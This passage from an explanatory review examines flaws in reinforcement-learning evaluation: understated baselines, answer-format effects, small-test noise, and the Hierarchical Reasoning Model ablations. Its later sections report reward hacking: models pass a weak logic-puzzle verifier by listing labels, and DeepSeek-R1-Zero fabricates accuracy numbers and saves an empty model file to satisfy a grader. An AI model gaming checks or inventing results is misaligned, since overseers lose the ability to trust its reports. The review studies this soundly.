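The format reward leaves the model 1.1 points below the corrected baseline, a difference within sampling error. Wang and colleagues also reported that the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues' figures for the untrained model average 25.0% on the same six benchmarks, which cuts the gain from 18.1 points to 10.7.

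For several of the other papers, the suspected fault is in the prompt or the sampling settings. Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains*, a second-hand summary of the essay, reports that Prabhudesai and colleagues' untrained model scored poorly on GSM8K because it did not follow the required output format. With the usual answer box, it beat the trained model. The model in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* did not surpass its starting model's official few-shot score, which the developer obtained by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. According to the summary, two more baselines were understated because the temperature was at or near zero. The summary is not reliable in every detail. It also suggests that the flaw in the one-problem paper was a temperature such as 0.1, but Wang and colleagues say they used Qwen's official evaluation code,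 with a temperature of 0 on MATH-500 and 0.6 on the small competition tests.

The correction's weakness is that it takes the trained score from one laboratory's set-up and the untrained score from another's. If the standardised set-up added 15 points to every model, subtracting its baseline would erase a real gain. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which reports a lower baseline than the developer does, similarly notes that a difference between protocols does not by itself show that either study made an error. Running both models in the same set-up would remove the difference in protocol.

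Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for three other versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning: SimpleRL-Zoo, LIMR and Oat-Zero. They scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, 12 to 15 points above the untrained model. The corrected gain from training with true rewards, 14.2 points, is within that range of gains. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Oat-Zero gained 21.8 points, almost exactly the corrected gain from training on one problem. The agreement could be partly luck because the methods differ, but it suggests that the correction is about the right size.

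It is harder to say which baseline is right. When Shao and colleagues tried placeholder text as a prompt, the untrained 7B model scored 68.8%, only 2 points below its score after training with random rewards. Chandak and colleagues admit that it is not fully fair to compare a few-shot baseline with a trained model that saw no examples in its prompt. They reply that training which improves reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training. That is a reasonable standard for claims of new ability, but an estimate of what the training added should use the same prompt for both models.

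A comparison between two trained models does not depend on the baseline. True rewards still beat random ones by 7.7 points after the correction. Training on one problem still works as well as training on the 1,209 problems Wang and colleagues used for comparison, since both runs ended at 73.6%. But if both runs mostly fixed the same formatting fault, the tie is weak evidence of how much data a model needs to learn mathematics.

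### Replies and corrections

In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team acknowledges that papers report different baselines, which makes their absolute scores less comparable. The team added experiments with several prompts and says its results held across them. It also found that the Python prompt described earlier raised the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter maths model's score by 24.2 points.

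Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement from training on some single problems to "format fixing", and say it also explains a similarly large part of the gain from the full training set. They maintain that training on certain problems does more than fix formatting. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, wrote in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that he had come to accept that much small-scale open RLVR research is partly about formatting, but that this doesn't invalidate the science.

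Researchers can also get a baseline wrong by testing the wrong model. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) reports that its authors had compared their trained model with a version saved one training epoch too early. With the right version, the gain on AIME 2025 fell from 40.0 points to 1.5. The error had also hidden a gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, where a loss of 0.8 points became a gain of 9.5. Nearly all the baseline scores had matched expectations, and only the recorded file path revealed the mistake.

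### Learning where the grader looks

A grading program typically searches the model's text for a box or a phrase such as "the answer is", extracts the answer from there and compares it with the key, so it cannot mark an answer written elsewhere. An untrained model often solves the problem but states the result in a different place, or keeps writing until it reaches the length limit. Reinforcement learning with the same kind of grader rewards only the answers it finds, so the model soon learns to put them in the right place.

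If C is the share of problems that the model solves and m is the share of its correct answers that the grader misses, the score without any false positives is

S = C(1 − m)

With C = 0.643 and m = 0.23, the score is about 0.495, close to the baseline in *Spurious Rewards*. Reducing m to zero adds 15 points without changing C. Training can do that, but so can a clearer prompt, a few worked examples or a more tolerant parser. This example assumes that missed answers account for the whole gap, but a poorly chosen temperature or a short length limit can also make a model fail problems it would otherwise solve.

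Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect without retraining any models. Lyu collected responses from untrained models and from the same models after reinforcement learning, then graded each response twice. The first grading used answer extractors from public code, several of which look first or only in the box. The second used one extractor that accepts an answer stated in the box or in the running text. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 30.6 points with a box-only extractor but by 9.8 points with the tolerant one. The other 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain, came from where the model put its answer.

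Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 once the effect of answer format was removed. Weighted by the size of each gain, format accounted for 82% of the improvement. The share was 77% when independent language models read the answers, using none of the code in Lyu's extractor. Prompting the models to box their answers lowered the share only from 82% to 79%, because the trained models still did so more often.

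Lyu's 82% does not describe any published score, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied the box-first extractors to benchmarks for which their developers had not used them. On a 32-billion-parameter pair, almost none of the gain came from format. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the trained and untrained models both boxed 96% to 97% of their readable answers, and the format gain was close to zero. Poor formatting can therefore explain a low MATH-500 baseline only where the evaluation did not get the untrained model to box its answers. It is unlikely to explain the 12 to 15 points that remained in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests.

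### What survived a standardised evaluation

Besides temperature and hardware, Hochlehnert and colleagues varied top-p, a setting that stops the model from choosing very unlikely words, and found that accuracy changed by up to 8%. Higher temperatures tended to raise peak scores but make results less stable, so a baseline measured at temperature 0 may be too low. Evaluation software usually mattered less, although one model scored 22.2% on AIME 2024 with one package and 17.7% with another. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the sampling settings for each model separately, because settings that suit the trained model can lower the untrained model's score.

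Their results depend on the starting model. The mostly insignificant gains reported earlier came from training a distilled model, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions. Training Qwen's base models produced clear gains, so their summary that reinforcement learning yields no meaningful improvement is too harsh. These gains were still usually smaller than those from Qwen's own instruction tuning, which brought the 7-billion-parameter maths model to 82.9% on MATH-500.

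These gains mostly did not appear on AIME 2025. LIMR raised that model's score from 20.7% to 30.7% on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 the score fell slightly, from 8.7% to 7.8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues read this as overfitting to older benchmarks. The contamination described earlier could also explain it, or AIME 2025 could just be a harder test, on which the model solves only two or three questions both before and after training.

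### Thirty questions

Tests as small as AIME cannot settle small differences. If a model has a 50% chance on each of n = 30 independent questions, the standard error of its score in one run is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091

or about 9 points. A 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 32% to 68%. For the difference between two such models, tested independently, the standard error is 9.1 × √2 ≈ 13 points, and a gain would have to reach about 25 points to pass the usual test of significance. Giving both models the same questions normally narrows this range, but a 5-point gain is still only one and a half questions. On the 500 questions of MATH-500, the standard error for one model is about 2.2 points, so chance cannot plausibly explain a 15-point gap between baselines.

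Repeated runs average out random variation in the model's answers, but not the luck of which 30 questions the examiners chose. A model that always solves the same 15 of the 30 would score 50% in every run, but its score on another 30 questions of the same kind could differ widely.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model ten times, which helps assess only the effect of run-to-run luck. Open-RS3's one-point gain on AIME 2024 is indistinguishable from zero because its standard error is about 2.1 points. DeepScaleR's gain is 8.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.6. Its similar gain on AIME 2025 makes it less likely that one lucky set of questions produced the result.

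### Equal budgets and extra answers

Tu and colleagues also describe papers that give the trained model more attempts than the untrained one. These papers score the trained model by pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly has a 94% chance (1 − 0.7⁸) of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. Two identical models could therefore appear to be 64 points apart if one got eight attempts and the other got one.

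To check published scores, Tu and colleagues re-ran seven trained models with a common verifier and matched settings, averaging accuracy over 32 attempts per question. On AIME 2024, six of the seven published scores were higher than the re-run ones. STILL-3 fell from 39.3% to 31.5% and Polaris-7B from 72.6% to 66.5%, while DAPO-Qwen-32B rose from 50.0% to 51.6%. Across all 14 comparisons in their main table, the published scores were only 2.2 points higher on average, and six were lower than the re-run scores. Some of the original evaluations used a different metric, so Tu and colleagues treat the differences as evidence that evaluation choices matter. The table covers only trained models, so it does not show how much each one gained over its starting point.

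Even with equal budgets, a trained model can still gain points by guessing on questions it used to leave blank. The 14-billion-parameter case described earlier is one example. In another, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 factual questions without a readable answer, while a version with reinforcement-learned reasoning left 63. On the questions both attempted, accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. Reporting accuracy on these shared questions helps readers tell whether a gain comes from better knowledge or extra guesses.

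Reinforcement learning may not have caused this change. A version of the same model trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions left 76 questions unanswered, so imitation alone was enough to produce nearly all of the drop. The count of unanswered questions also includes any answer that the extractor could not read, so it mixes formatting failures with abstentions.

Tu and colleagues nevertheless consider RLVR effective and ready for use in domains where a program can check the answers. They think claims about better reasoning should stay provisional until researchers have matched budgets, tracked abstentions and checked for contamination. In their data, DeepSeek-R1 left fewer questions unanswered than DeepSeek-V3 (81 compared with 480) and was also more accurate on the shared questions (34.6% compared with 27.5%). In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, Open-Reasoner-Zero raised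 Qwen2.5-7B from 64.6% to 83.9% on MATH-500 and from 0.0% to 15.7% on AIME 2025. It also beat Qwen's instruction-tuned version, which scored 77.1% and 7.3%.

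## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: which part earned the score

Researchers can measure a baseline correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it if it differs from the new method in more than one way. This happened with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small puzzle-solving network from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that HRM scored 40.3% on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Their baseline, a transformer (the standard network design behind language models) with the same number of parameters, scored 21.0%. (ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives HRM's score as 41%.) Wang, Li and colleagues attributed HRM's ability to its two-level, brain-inspired architecture.

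ARC-AGI-1 is a predecessor of the game-like ARC-AGI-3. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The solver then receives a new input grid and has two attempts to produce exactly the right output. Each task has its own rule, so the benchmark is meant to test whether a solver can work out a new rule from a few examples.

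HRM has only 27 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 tasks, yet its reported score was higher than the 34.5% that OpenAI's o3-mini-high achieved. In a press release carried by ACN Newswire, Guan Wang, the company's chief executive and the paper's first author, said the model "actually thinks and reasons like a person".

### How HRM works

HRM keeps two internal states, lists of numbers that it revises as it works. A low-level module is supposed to handle fast, detailed computation, and a high-level module slow, abstract planning. Both are four-layer transformers of identical design. With x for the input grid, their updates are

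z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

On each puzzle, the model goes through these steps:

1. The low-level module updates its state twice, while the high-level state stays fixed.
2. The high-level module updates its state once, using the low-level result.
3. The model repeats both steps, then reads a predicted grid off the high-level state.
4. An outer loop carries both states into another round, for up to 16 rounds.

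Training compares the model's prediction with the correct grid after every round and updates the model's weights, so the model is trained to improve its own unfinished answers. A learned halting signal determines when to move on to another puzzle. During testing, the original code runs all 16 rounds.

The score also depends on data augmentation. Wang and colleagues made about 1,000 variants of each task by rotating, flipping and shifting the grids and swapping colours. At test time, HRM produces an answer for every variant, the software reverses the transformations on those answers, and the two most common results become its two attempts.

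The least obvious component is the puzzle identifier, a code for the task and variant. A language model usually gets a task's example pairs in its prompt, but HRM receives only one input grid and this code. It must learn which transformation goes with each code during training, so it can only attempt tasks whose example pairs were in its training data. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it on the example pairs of the evaluation tasks and withheld the test answers. ARC Prize agrees that this involved no leakage.

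The headline figure of 27 million parameters evidently leaves out the identifiers. According to *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), each variant of each task has its own list of 512 learned numbers at the model size used. For 960 training tasks with 1,000 variants each, that makes up to about 490 million numbers.

### The check on hidden tasks

ARC Prize tested HRM on tasks that are not available online. HRM scored 32% on 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which ARC Prize called impressive for such a small model. On 120 tasks from the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 2%, or two or three tasks, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

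The 9-point drop from the public score is not strong evidence of overfitting. The two sets of ARC-AGI-1 tasks may differ in difficulty, and the difference in scores has a standard error of about 5 points. ARC Prize would have expected an overfitted model to score around 10% or less. It concluded that it had approximately reproduced the original result.

This check tests the whole procedure, including fresh training on the hidden tasks' example pairs. It doesn't show that a finished HRM can solve a task it has never trained on, which the identifier makes impossible. The hidden-task score also weakens the comparison with language models, whose scores Wang and colleagues took from the official leaderboard. ARC Prize verifies commercial models on hidden tasks too, so o3-mini-high's 34.5% should probably be compared with HRM's 32% rather than its 40.3%. A difference of 2.5 points on 100 tasks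 could easily be due to chance.

### Separating the architecture from the loop

Wang and colleagues' comparison could not show what the two-level architecture contributed, because HRM differed from the baseline in both its architecture and its adaptive halting loop. ARC Prize separated the two by putting a transformer of the same size into HRM's training pipeline and keeping everything else fixed. The table uses the figures Jolicoeur-Martineau gives for these experiments.

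| Network | One round | With the outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | about the same as HRM | 35.7% |
| HRM | 19% | 39.0% |

The two-level architecture added 3.3 points with the loop and roughly nothing without it. The loop added 20 points to HRM. The original comparison was in effect between the top-left and bottom-right cells, and the architecture got the credit for a difference that came mostly from the loop.

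Even the small remaining advantage may overstate the architecture's contribution. ARC Prize put the gap at up to about 5 points, but it did not tune the transformer's settings, and HRM used more computation. Changing the number of high-level or low-level steps lowered HRM's score, so the inner design has some effect. But a system tuned around one setting often does worse with another, whether or not it has a useful hierarchy.

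Going from one round to two raised HRM's score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using more rounds in training, and extra rounds at test time added much less. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but tested with one scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one.

Wang and colleagues also offered evidence from the network's internal states. After training on Sudoku, the high-level state varied along about 90 effective dimensions and the low-level state along about 30, a ratio similar to one measured in the mouse cortex. An untrained copy showed no such difference. The two modules evidently came to do different things, but this doesn't show that the difference helped to solve puzzles, and they call the evidence correlational.

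### Learning from the evaluation tasks

HRM's training set had 400 ARC training tasks, 160 tasks from the related ConceptARC benchmark, and the example pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks. When ARC Prize removed the ARC training tasks and the ConceptARC tasks, the score fell from 41% to 31%. HRM therefore reached about three quarters of its original score by training only on the evaluation tasks' example pairs.

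The model never trained on the test answers, although ARC Prize's description of this as "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks" is easy to misread that way. The example pairs are part of the question, and any solver is supposed to study them. HRM studies them through test-time training, adjusting its weights, and then has to apply what it learned to a new grid. That is arguably a fair way to solve an ARC task, but the result undercuts the idea that HRM learned a general reasoning skill from 1,000 examples and carried it over to unfamiliar problems.

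Training on the other 560 tasks added 10 points, so some transfer between tasks did occur. Training on one evaluation task may also have improved results on others. ARC Prize speculated that training on each task separately would give about 21%, the score of an earlier method by Liao and Gu that trains this way, but it did not have time to run the experiment.

The augmentation results are less damaging to the paper. Using 300 variants per task gave nearly the same score as 1,000, and 30 variants came within 4% of the maximum. So HRM needs varied training examples, though far fewer than Wang and colleagues used. As with the outer loop, augmentation helped more during training than at test time.

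Wang and colleagues do not appear to have published a detailed reply, but they defended the identifiers in conversation with ARC Prize. They said that earlier versions of HRM had received the example pairs as part of the input, which worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but that identifiers did significantly better on the small official one. ARC Prize did not test this claim. If true, it would justify the identifiers as a practical choice, but it would not show whether the hierarchy matters. Three months after the ablations, Fortune (2025) reported that the founders believed HRM could "surpass transformers entirely", although both of its modules are made of transformer layers.

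### A smaller model without the hierarchy

If the hierarchy contributes little, a model without it should do about as well. Jolicoeur-Martineau built one, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters. TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40.3% and 5.0%. These results show that a model can reach HRM's scores without the hierarchy, but they don't isolate the effect of removing it, because TRM also changed the training.

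Jolicoeur-Martineau's own ablations used Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. TRM solved 87.4% of them with one network and 82.4% with two. Merging its two states into one lowered the score to 71.9%, so keeping two states does help. Jolicoeur-Martineau explains that one state holds the current answer and the other holds the working, an account that doesn't rely on levels of abstraction or the brain. The training method had the largest effect. HRM traces errors back through only the last two of its six module updates, and using a similar approximation in TRM cut the score to 56.5%.

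Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in a critique also titled *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, ran a more direct test on the same puzzles. They removed HRM's high-level module, doubled the low-level one to eight layers, and got similar accuracy.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, then measured how much voting contributed to TRM's score, using the version that ARC Prize had published for verification. On the 400 public tasks, a single pass over the original grid scored 29.25%, and voting over 1,000 variants raised this by 10.75 points to 40.00%. Voting is a legitimate use of computation because it requires no access to the answers, but a comparison with a model that answers once should take it into account. ARC Prize had found that voting mattered little for HRM. The two findings may be compatible, because ARC Prize mainly varied the number of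 votes, and a few votes could already provide most of the benefit.

When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the correct identifiers with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero. The identifier is TRM's only link to a task's example pairs, and a person who saw the test grid without any examples would not know which rule to apply either. The result therefore does not prove that TRM had memorised the answers. Roye-Azar and colleagues do not regard it as label leakage, and hypothesise that the identifier works like a key that retrieves a stored procedure for the task. In practice, TRM, like HRM, has to train on new tasks before it can be used on them.

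They also found that TRM reached 38.25% after its first recursion step and 40.50% after its fourth, and that extending the recursion to six steps did not change the score. This fits ARC Prize's finding that repetition matters mainly during training. They tested one saved model on one benchmark, and that model used fewer steps than the strongest version in the original paper.

### Reasoning or guessing

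People can agree on which part of HRM earned the score and still disagree about whether the system reasons. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined HRM on Sudoku-Extreme and concluded that it appears to guess. Their findings provide little direct evidence about ARC, where the model has to infer a rule instead of following a known one.

Ren and Liu first gave HRM Sudoku puzzles with only one row or one cell missing. It often found the answer and then changed it to a wrong one in later rounds, keeping a stable solution only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it failed to fill a single empty cell. A person who understood Sudoku would not make these mistakes. However, HRM had trained only on very hard puzzles, and the failures disappeared when Ren and Liu added partly solved ones to its training data. Accuracy on the hard puzzles also rose, from 54.5%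 to 59.9%. Unfamiliar inputs may therefore explain the failures just as well as guessing does.

Their second observation, which is harder to dismiss, is that HRM's error on individual puzzles usually stayed level for many rounds and then suddenly fell to zero. In other cases, the model settled on a wrong grid and never left it. Ren and Liu treated each run as a guess and gave the model more guesses by rewriting each puzzle in several equivalent forms and using several saved versions of the network. Together with the extra training data, this raised accuracy to 96.9%.

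Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, describe the same behaviour as repeated refinement that takes account of the puzzle's constraints. The average number of wrong cells fell steadily over 16 rounds. Freezing the high-level state early lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and freezing it later lowered accuracy by less. However, the average doesn't show whether individual puzzles improve gradually, because puzzles that jump to the solution at different rounds also produce a smooth average curve, as Ren and Liu saw in their data. Rodrigues and Kang's comparison of architectures is more conclusive. A recurrent transformer with a single state solved slightly more Sudoku puzzles than HRM.

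Researchers also disagree about the role of extra rounds. Ge and colleagues let HRM's halting signal stop the model during testing, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from about 55% to over 90%. They attribute the gain to stopping before the model could change a correct answer to a wrong one. But Ren and Liu found that on these hard puzzles HRM kept a correct answer once it had one. If so, stopping early should have made little difference.

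Guessing is not necessarily a shortcut here, because each puzzle has only one solution and a model is very unlikely to complete a whole grid correctly by luck. Even Tdoku, the conventional solver that Wang and colleagues used to rate the puzzles, needs an average of 22 guesses per puzzle, and it backs out of the wrong ones. HRM sometimes does something similar, but in Ren and Liu's tests it could also stay stuck on a wrong grid. HRM's correct grids are good evidence that it can solve many hard puzzles, but much weaker evidence that it does so by planning at two levels or by thinking like a person.

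## Logic puzzles: listing the answers instead of finding the rule

A Sudoku has only one solution, so a program can fully check a finished grid. Many other puzzles have several acceptable answers, and a verifier that allows for all of them may also accept answers that avoid the problem. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found this with logic puzzles about trains. Some models trained with RLVR repeated labels from the question instead of finding the rule behind them. It is harder to tell whether RLVR caused this.

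### The train puzzle

The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. Each puzzle describes eastbound and westbound trains by the properties of their cars, such as colour, length and load. The model has to write a rule that separates the two groups, using the logic programming language Prolog. The 20 difficulty levels range from two trains and a rule with one condition to 32 trains and a rule with five.

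In the simplest example, train0 is eastbound and has a red car, while train1 is westbound and has a blue one. The intended answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car:

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

A model can also write

`eastbound(train0).`

which only repeats a label from the question. The verifier runs the output on the given trains and accepts it if every eastbound train comes out as eastbound and no westbound train does. Both outputs pass.

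Checking only the labels makes sense because the same rule can be written many ways in Prolog, and quite different rules can fit the same trains, so comparing the output with the hidden rule would reject valid answers. But the prompt asks for the shortest rule that works, in the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body", and a list of trains doesn't meet that request. Like a thin test suite for code, the label check can pass an answer that doesn't do what was asked.

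### Renaming the trains

Helff and colleagues detect these lists with what they call isomorphic perturbation testing. They give every train and car a new name, keep all their properties, and run the model's original output on the renamed puzzle. In the example, train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and their cars become c1 and c2, but the first car is still red and the second still blue.

| Model's output | Original names | New names |
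|---|---|---|
| A train with a red car is eastbound | passes | passes |
| train0 is eastbound | passes | fails |
| A train that contains car0 is eastbound | passes | fails |

The red-car rule correctly labels t1 as eastbound. The list mentions only train0, which no longer exists, so t1 gets no label and the output fails. Helff and colleagues count an output as a shortcut if it passes with the original names and fails with the new ones.

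The last row of the table shows a list disguised as a rule. On one of the harder puzzles, GPT-5 wrote such a rule, which called a train eastbound if it contained any of several cars identified by name. The rule would have passed a test that renamed the trains but not the cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have pushed models to conceal the exploit. That is possible, but the prompt requires a rule in this form, so a model could have written the same thing just by listing cars in the required format. The researchers had no access to the reasoning of OpenAI's models, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

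The test needs only the model's output, so it works on closed models. However, it catches only lists that rely on names. A long rule that described each eastbound train by its own combination of colours and loads would pass both checks without capturing any common pattern. Trying the rule on new trains would expose many such answers, but it could also reject a general rule that fits all the given trains and differs from the hidden one.

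### Which models took the shortcut

Helff and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of 1,000 puzzles, 50 from each level. The models they classed as not trained with RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, never took the shortcut. GPT-5-mini took it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. Across all models, they counted 40 shortcuts in levels 1–10 and 458 in levels 11–20.

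The table covers the models they classed as trained with RLVR, except for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3, which took no shortcuts and solved almost none of the harder puzzles. The table's counts come from a breakdown by difficulty that differs by one from some of the totals above. The last two columns cover levels 16–20, and the final one counts shortcuts as correct answers, as a verifier that checked only labels would.

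| Model | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 | Hardest levels, real rules | Hardest levels, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 23% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 37 | 331 | 3% | 77% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2% | 5% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |

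On the hardest levels, a label check would have scored GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, 27 points above GPT-5, although GPT-5-nano found a real rule for only 3% of the puzzles. The formula S = C + (1 − C)E predicts this reversal when one model has a much larger E. GPT-5-nano got credit on about 76% of the puzzles it did not solve, and GPT-5 on less than 1%. The public leaderboard does not seem to have this error, since *SLR* reports a score of 2% for GPT-5-nano on the same levels.

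Higher reasoning effort also helped GPT-5-mini find real rules. But at high effort, it listed trains on 42% of the hardest puzzles it failed to solve, compared with about 9% at medium effort and none at low. Because the model is the same throughout, this is good evidence that more reasoning made the shortcut more common, but it doesn't show whether RLVR introduced the shortcut.

### Why the comparison does not isolate RLVR

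Helff and colleagues describe the shortcut as specific to RLVR-trained models. The counts better support a weaker claim, since GPT-5-nano alone accounts for almost three quarters of the shortcuts, and the two original Olmo-3 models, whose RLVR training is public, never used it. The project's page for the test, *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, says only that "some LLMs" abandon rule induction.

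It is also uncertain which models were trained with RLVR. Helff and colleagues mark the OpenAI models' training methods as presumed. They list the Ministral models as reasoning models without RLVR, but the developer's report, *Ministral 3* (2026), describes GRPO training on mathematics and code for the reasoning versions. Only the instruction-following versions were trained without it. If Helff and colleagues tested the reasoning versions, then three more RLVR-trained models took no shortcuts. If they tested the instruction-following versions, their comparison probably has no model trained to reason at length without RLVR, so it cannot separate the effect of RLVR from that of long reasoning.

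Even with perfect labels, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini would still differ in age, training data, size and much else. Olmo-3 and Olmo-3.1 are a closer match, because Helff and colleagues describe the newer model as having the same training with more RLVR. Olmo-3.1's 13 shortcuts are consistent with the idea that longer training brings out the behaviour, but 13 in 1,000 is a small number. Olmo-3.1 also solved fewer of the easiest puzzles (81%, compared with 99% for Olmo-3), so the two models differ in more than their use of shortcuts.

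### Training with two verifiers

A separate experiment avoids these problems. Helff and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo-3 in two runs on SLR-Bench, using the standard Olmo-3 procedure for RLVR. The runs differed only in the reward, which came from the ordinary label check in one and from the check with new names in the other. Each run lasted about 500 steps. Throughout both runs, the researchers recorded the rewards that the model's outputs would earn under each check, on a scale with a maximum of 10.

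With the label check, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. After that, the label reward kept rising while the reward under new names levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points by the end. With the renaming check, the gap stayed close to zero.

Both runs used RLVR, so the difference between them measures the effect of the verifier. RLVR taught the shortcut only in the run where the verifier gave credit for lists of names.

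The experiment used one small model, with one run for each verifier. Results of random-reward experiments on mathematics varied a lot between seeds, so step 250 is probably not a reliable turning point, though luck is an unlikely explanation for a gap of 3.5 points in one run and almost none in the other. We cannot tell from the renaming check whether the second model learned to list trains by their properties instead. All the puzzles come from the same domain, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or causal reasoning.

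This experiment is also limited evidence about the OpenAI models. Olmo learned to list trains because it was rewarded for doing so. For GPT-5-nano to have acquired the shortcut in a similar way, it would have had to train on puzzles like these, or learn the shortcut from a weak verifier for another task and then apply it here. The experiment makes such an origin plausible but tests neither possibility.

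### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

Another way to look for an effect of reinforcement learning is to compare two models that share a starting point. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) does this with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and pre-training. V3's later training relied mainly on supervised examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning.

The benchmark gives models practical computing jobs, such as cleaning data or searching logs, in a sandbox with files and tools. Every job can be done honestly, but the sandbox also allows shortcuts. In one job, a model had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and found that it required only three numbers and a model file. It made up plausible numbers and saved an empty file. The visible check accepted the submission, but Thaman's hidden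 grader recomputed the results and detected the fabrication.

V3 exploited the set-up in 0.6% of runs (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. R1-Zero also completed slightly more jobs (81.2% compared with 77.8%), but a run can count as successful even if the model copied the answer from a file it was not supposed to use, so some of that lead may come from exploitation.

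Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in their whole post-training. R1-Zero had extra reinforcement learning, but it also lacked the supervised training that could have taught V3 to do a task as asked. Either difference could explain the gap. The two Olmo runs, by contrast, differed only in the verifier.

The wider results also count against the idea that reinforcement learning always has this effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Thaman describes as trained partly with reinforcement learning, exploited none of the standard jobs. On harder versions with the same loopholes, their exploit rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, and the other 11 models' rates also rose. This matches the trend in the train puzzles, where shortcuts became more common as honest solutions became harder to find. When Thaman closed many of the loopholes, for example by removing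 unnecessary files and protecting the grader, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the share of jobs completed did not change significantly.

### The right number from the wrong sequence

Comparing a single model before and after RLVR avoids most of the differences between DeepSeek's two models. Alam and Rastogi (2025) made this comparison in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two problems with exact solutions. In activity scheduling, the model must pick as many activities as possible whose times don't overlap. In the longest increasing subsequence problem, it must find the longest set of numbers in a row that rises from left to right, and it can skip numbers. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the answer is 335, 452, 606, which has length 3.

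The model had to give both the chosen items and how many there were, but the first reward checked only the number. A model could therefore be rewarded for correctly guessing a small number without finding the items. Alam and Rastogi built every problem to have exactly one best solution, so they could check the items separately. They sampled 256 answers to each test problem and took the most common one.

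On scheduling, training with the number-only reward raised the share of correct numbers from about 24% to 68%. The share of fully correct schedules also rose, from 0.4% to 34%, so the model had become better at the problem. On subsequences, the model gave more correct numbers but not more correct sequences, so a score based only on the number would have shown progress on both problems. During training on subsequences, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only a short final answer. When Alam and Rastogi added a small reward for showing reasoning, the share of answers containing Python code rose from 35.1% to 100%, but the model didn't work through the code to get the result.

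Alam and Rastogi conclude that the model had learned superficial heuristics on the subsequence task. They tried to predict its answers from simple features of the input, such as how often the numbers rise. The features explained 74% of the variation in the trained model's answers and none in the untrained model's. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of the features are rough methods for solving the problem and would also predict the answers of a model that solved it perfectly. Models trained to give the exact sequence were slightly more predictable, at 78%. The better evidence is that the model got more of the lengths right without finding more of the sequences.

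When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only the exact list of items, the share of correct schedules rose from 34% to 72%, and the share of correct subsequences rose from about 8% to 42%. As in the Olmo runs, the model learned more of the intended task when the verifier checked more of it. Most of these experiments used one model, although Llama-3.1-8B showed similar trends with the number-only reward.

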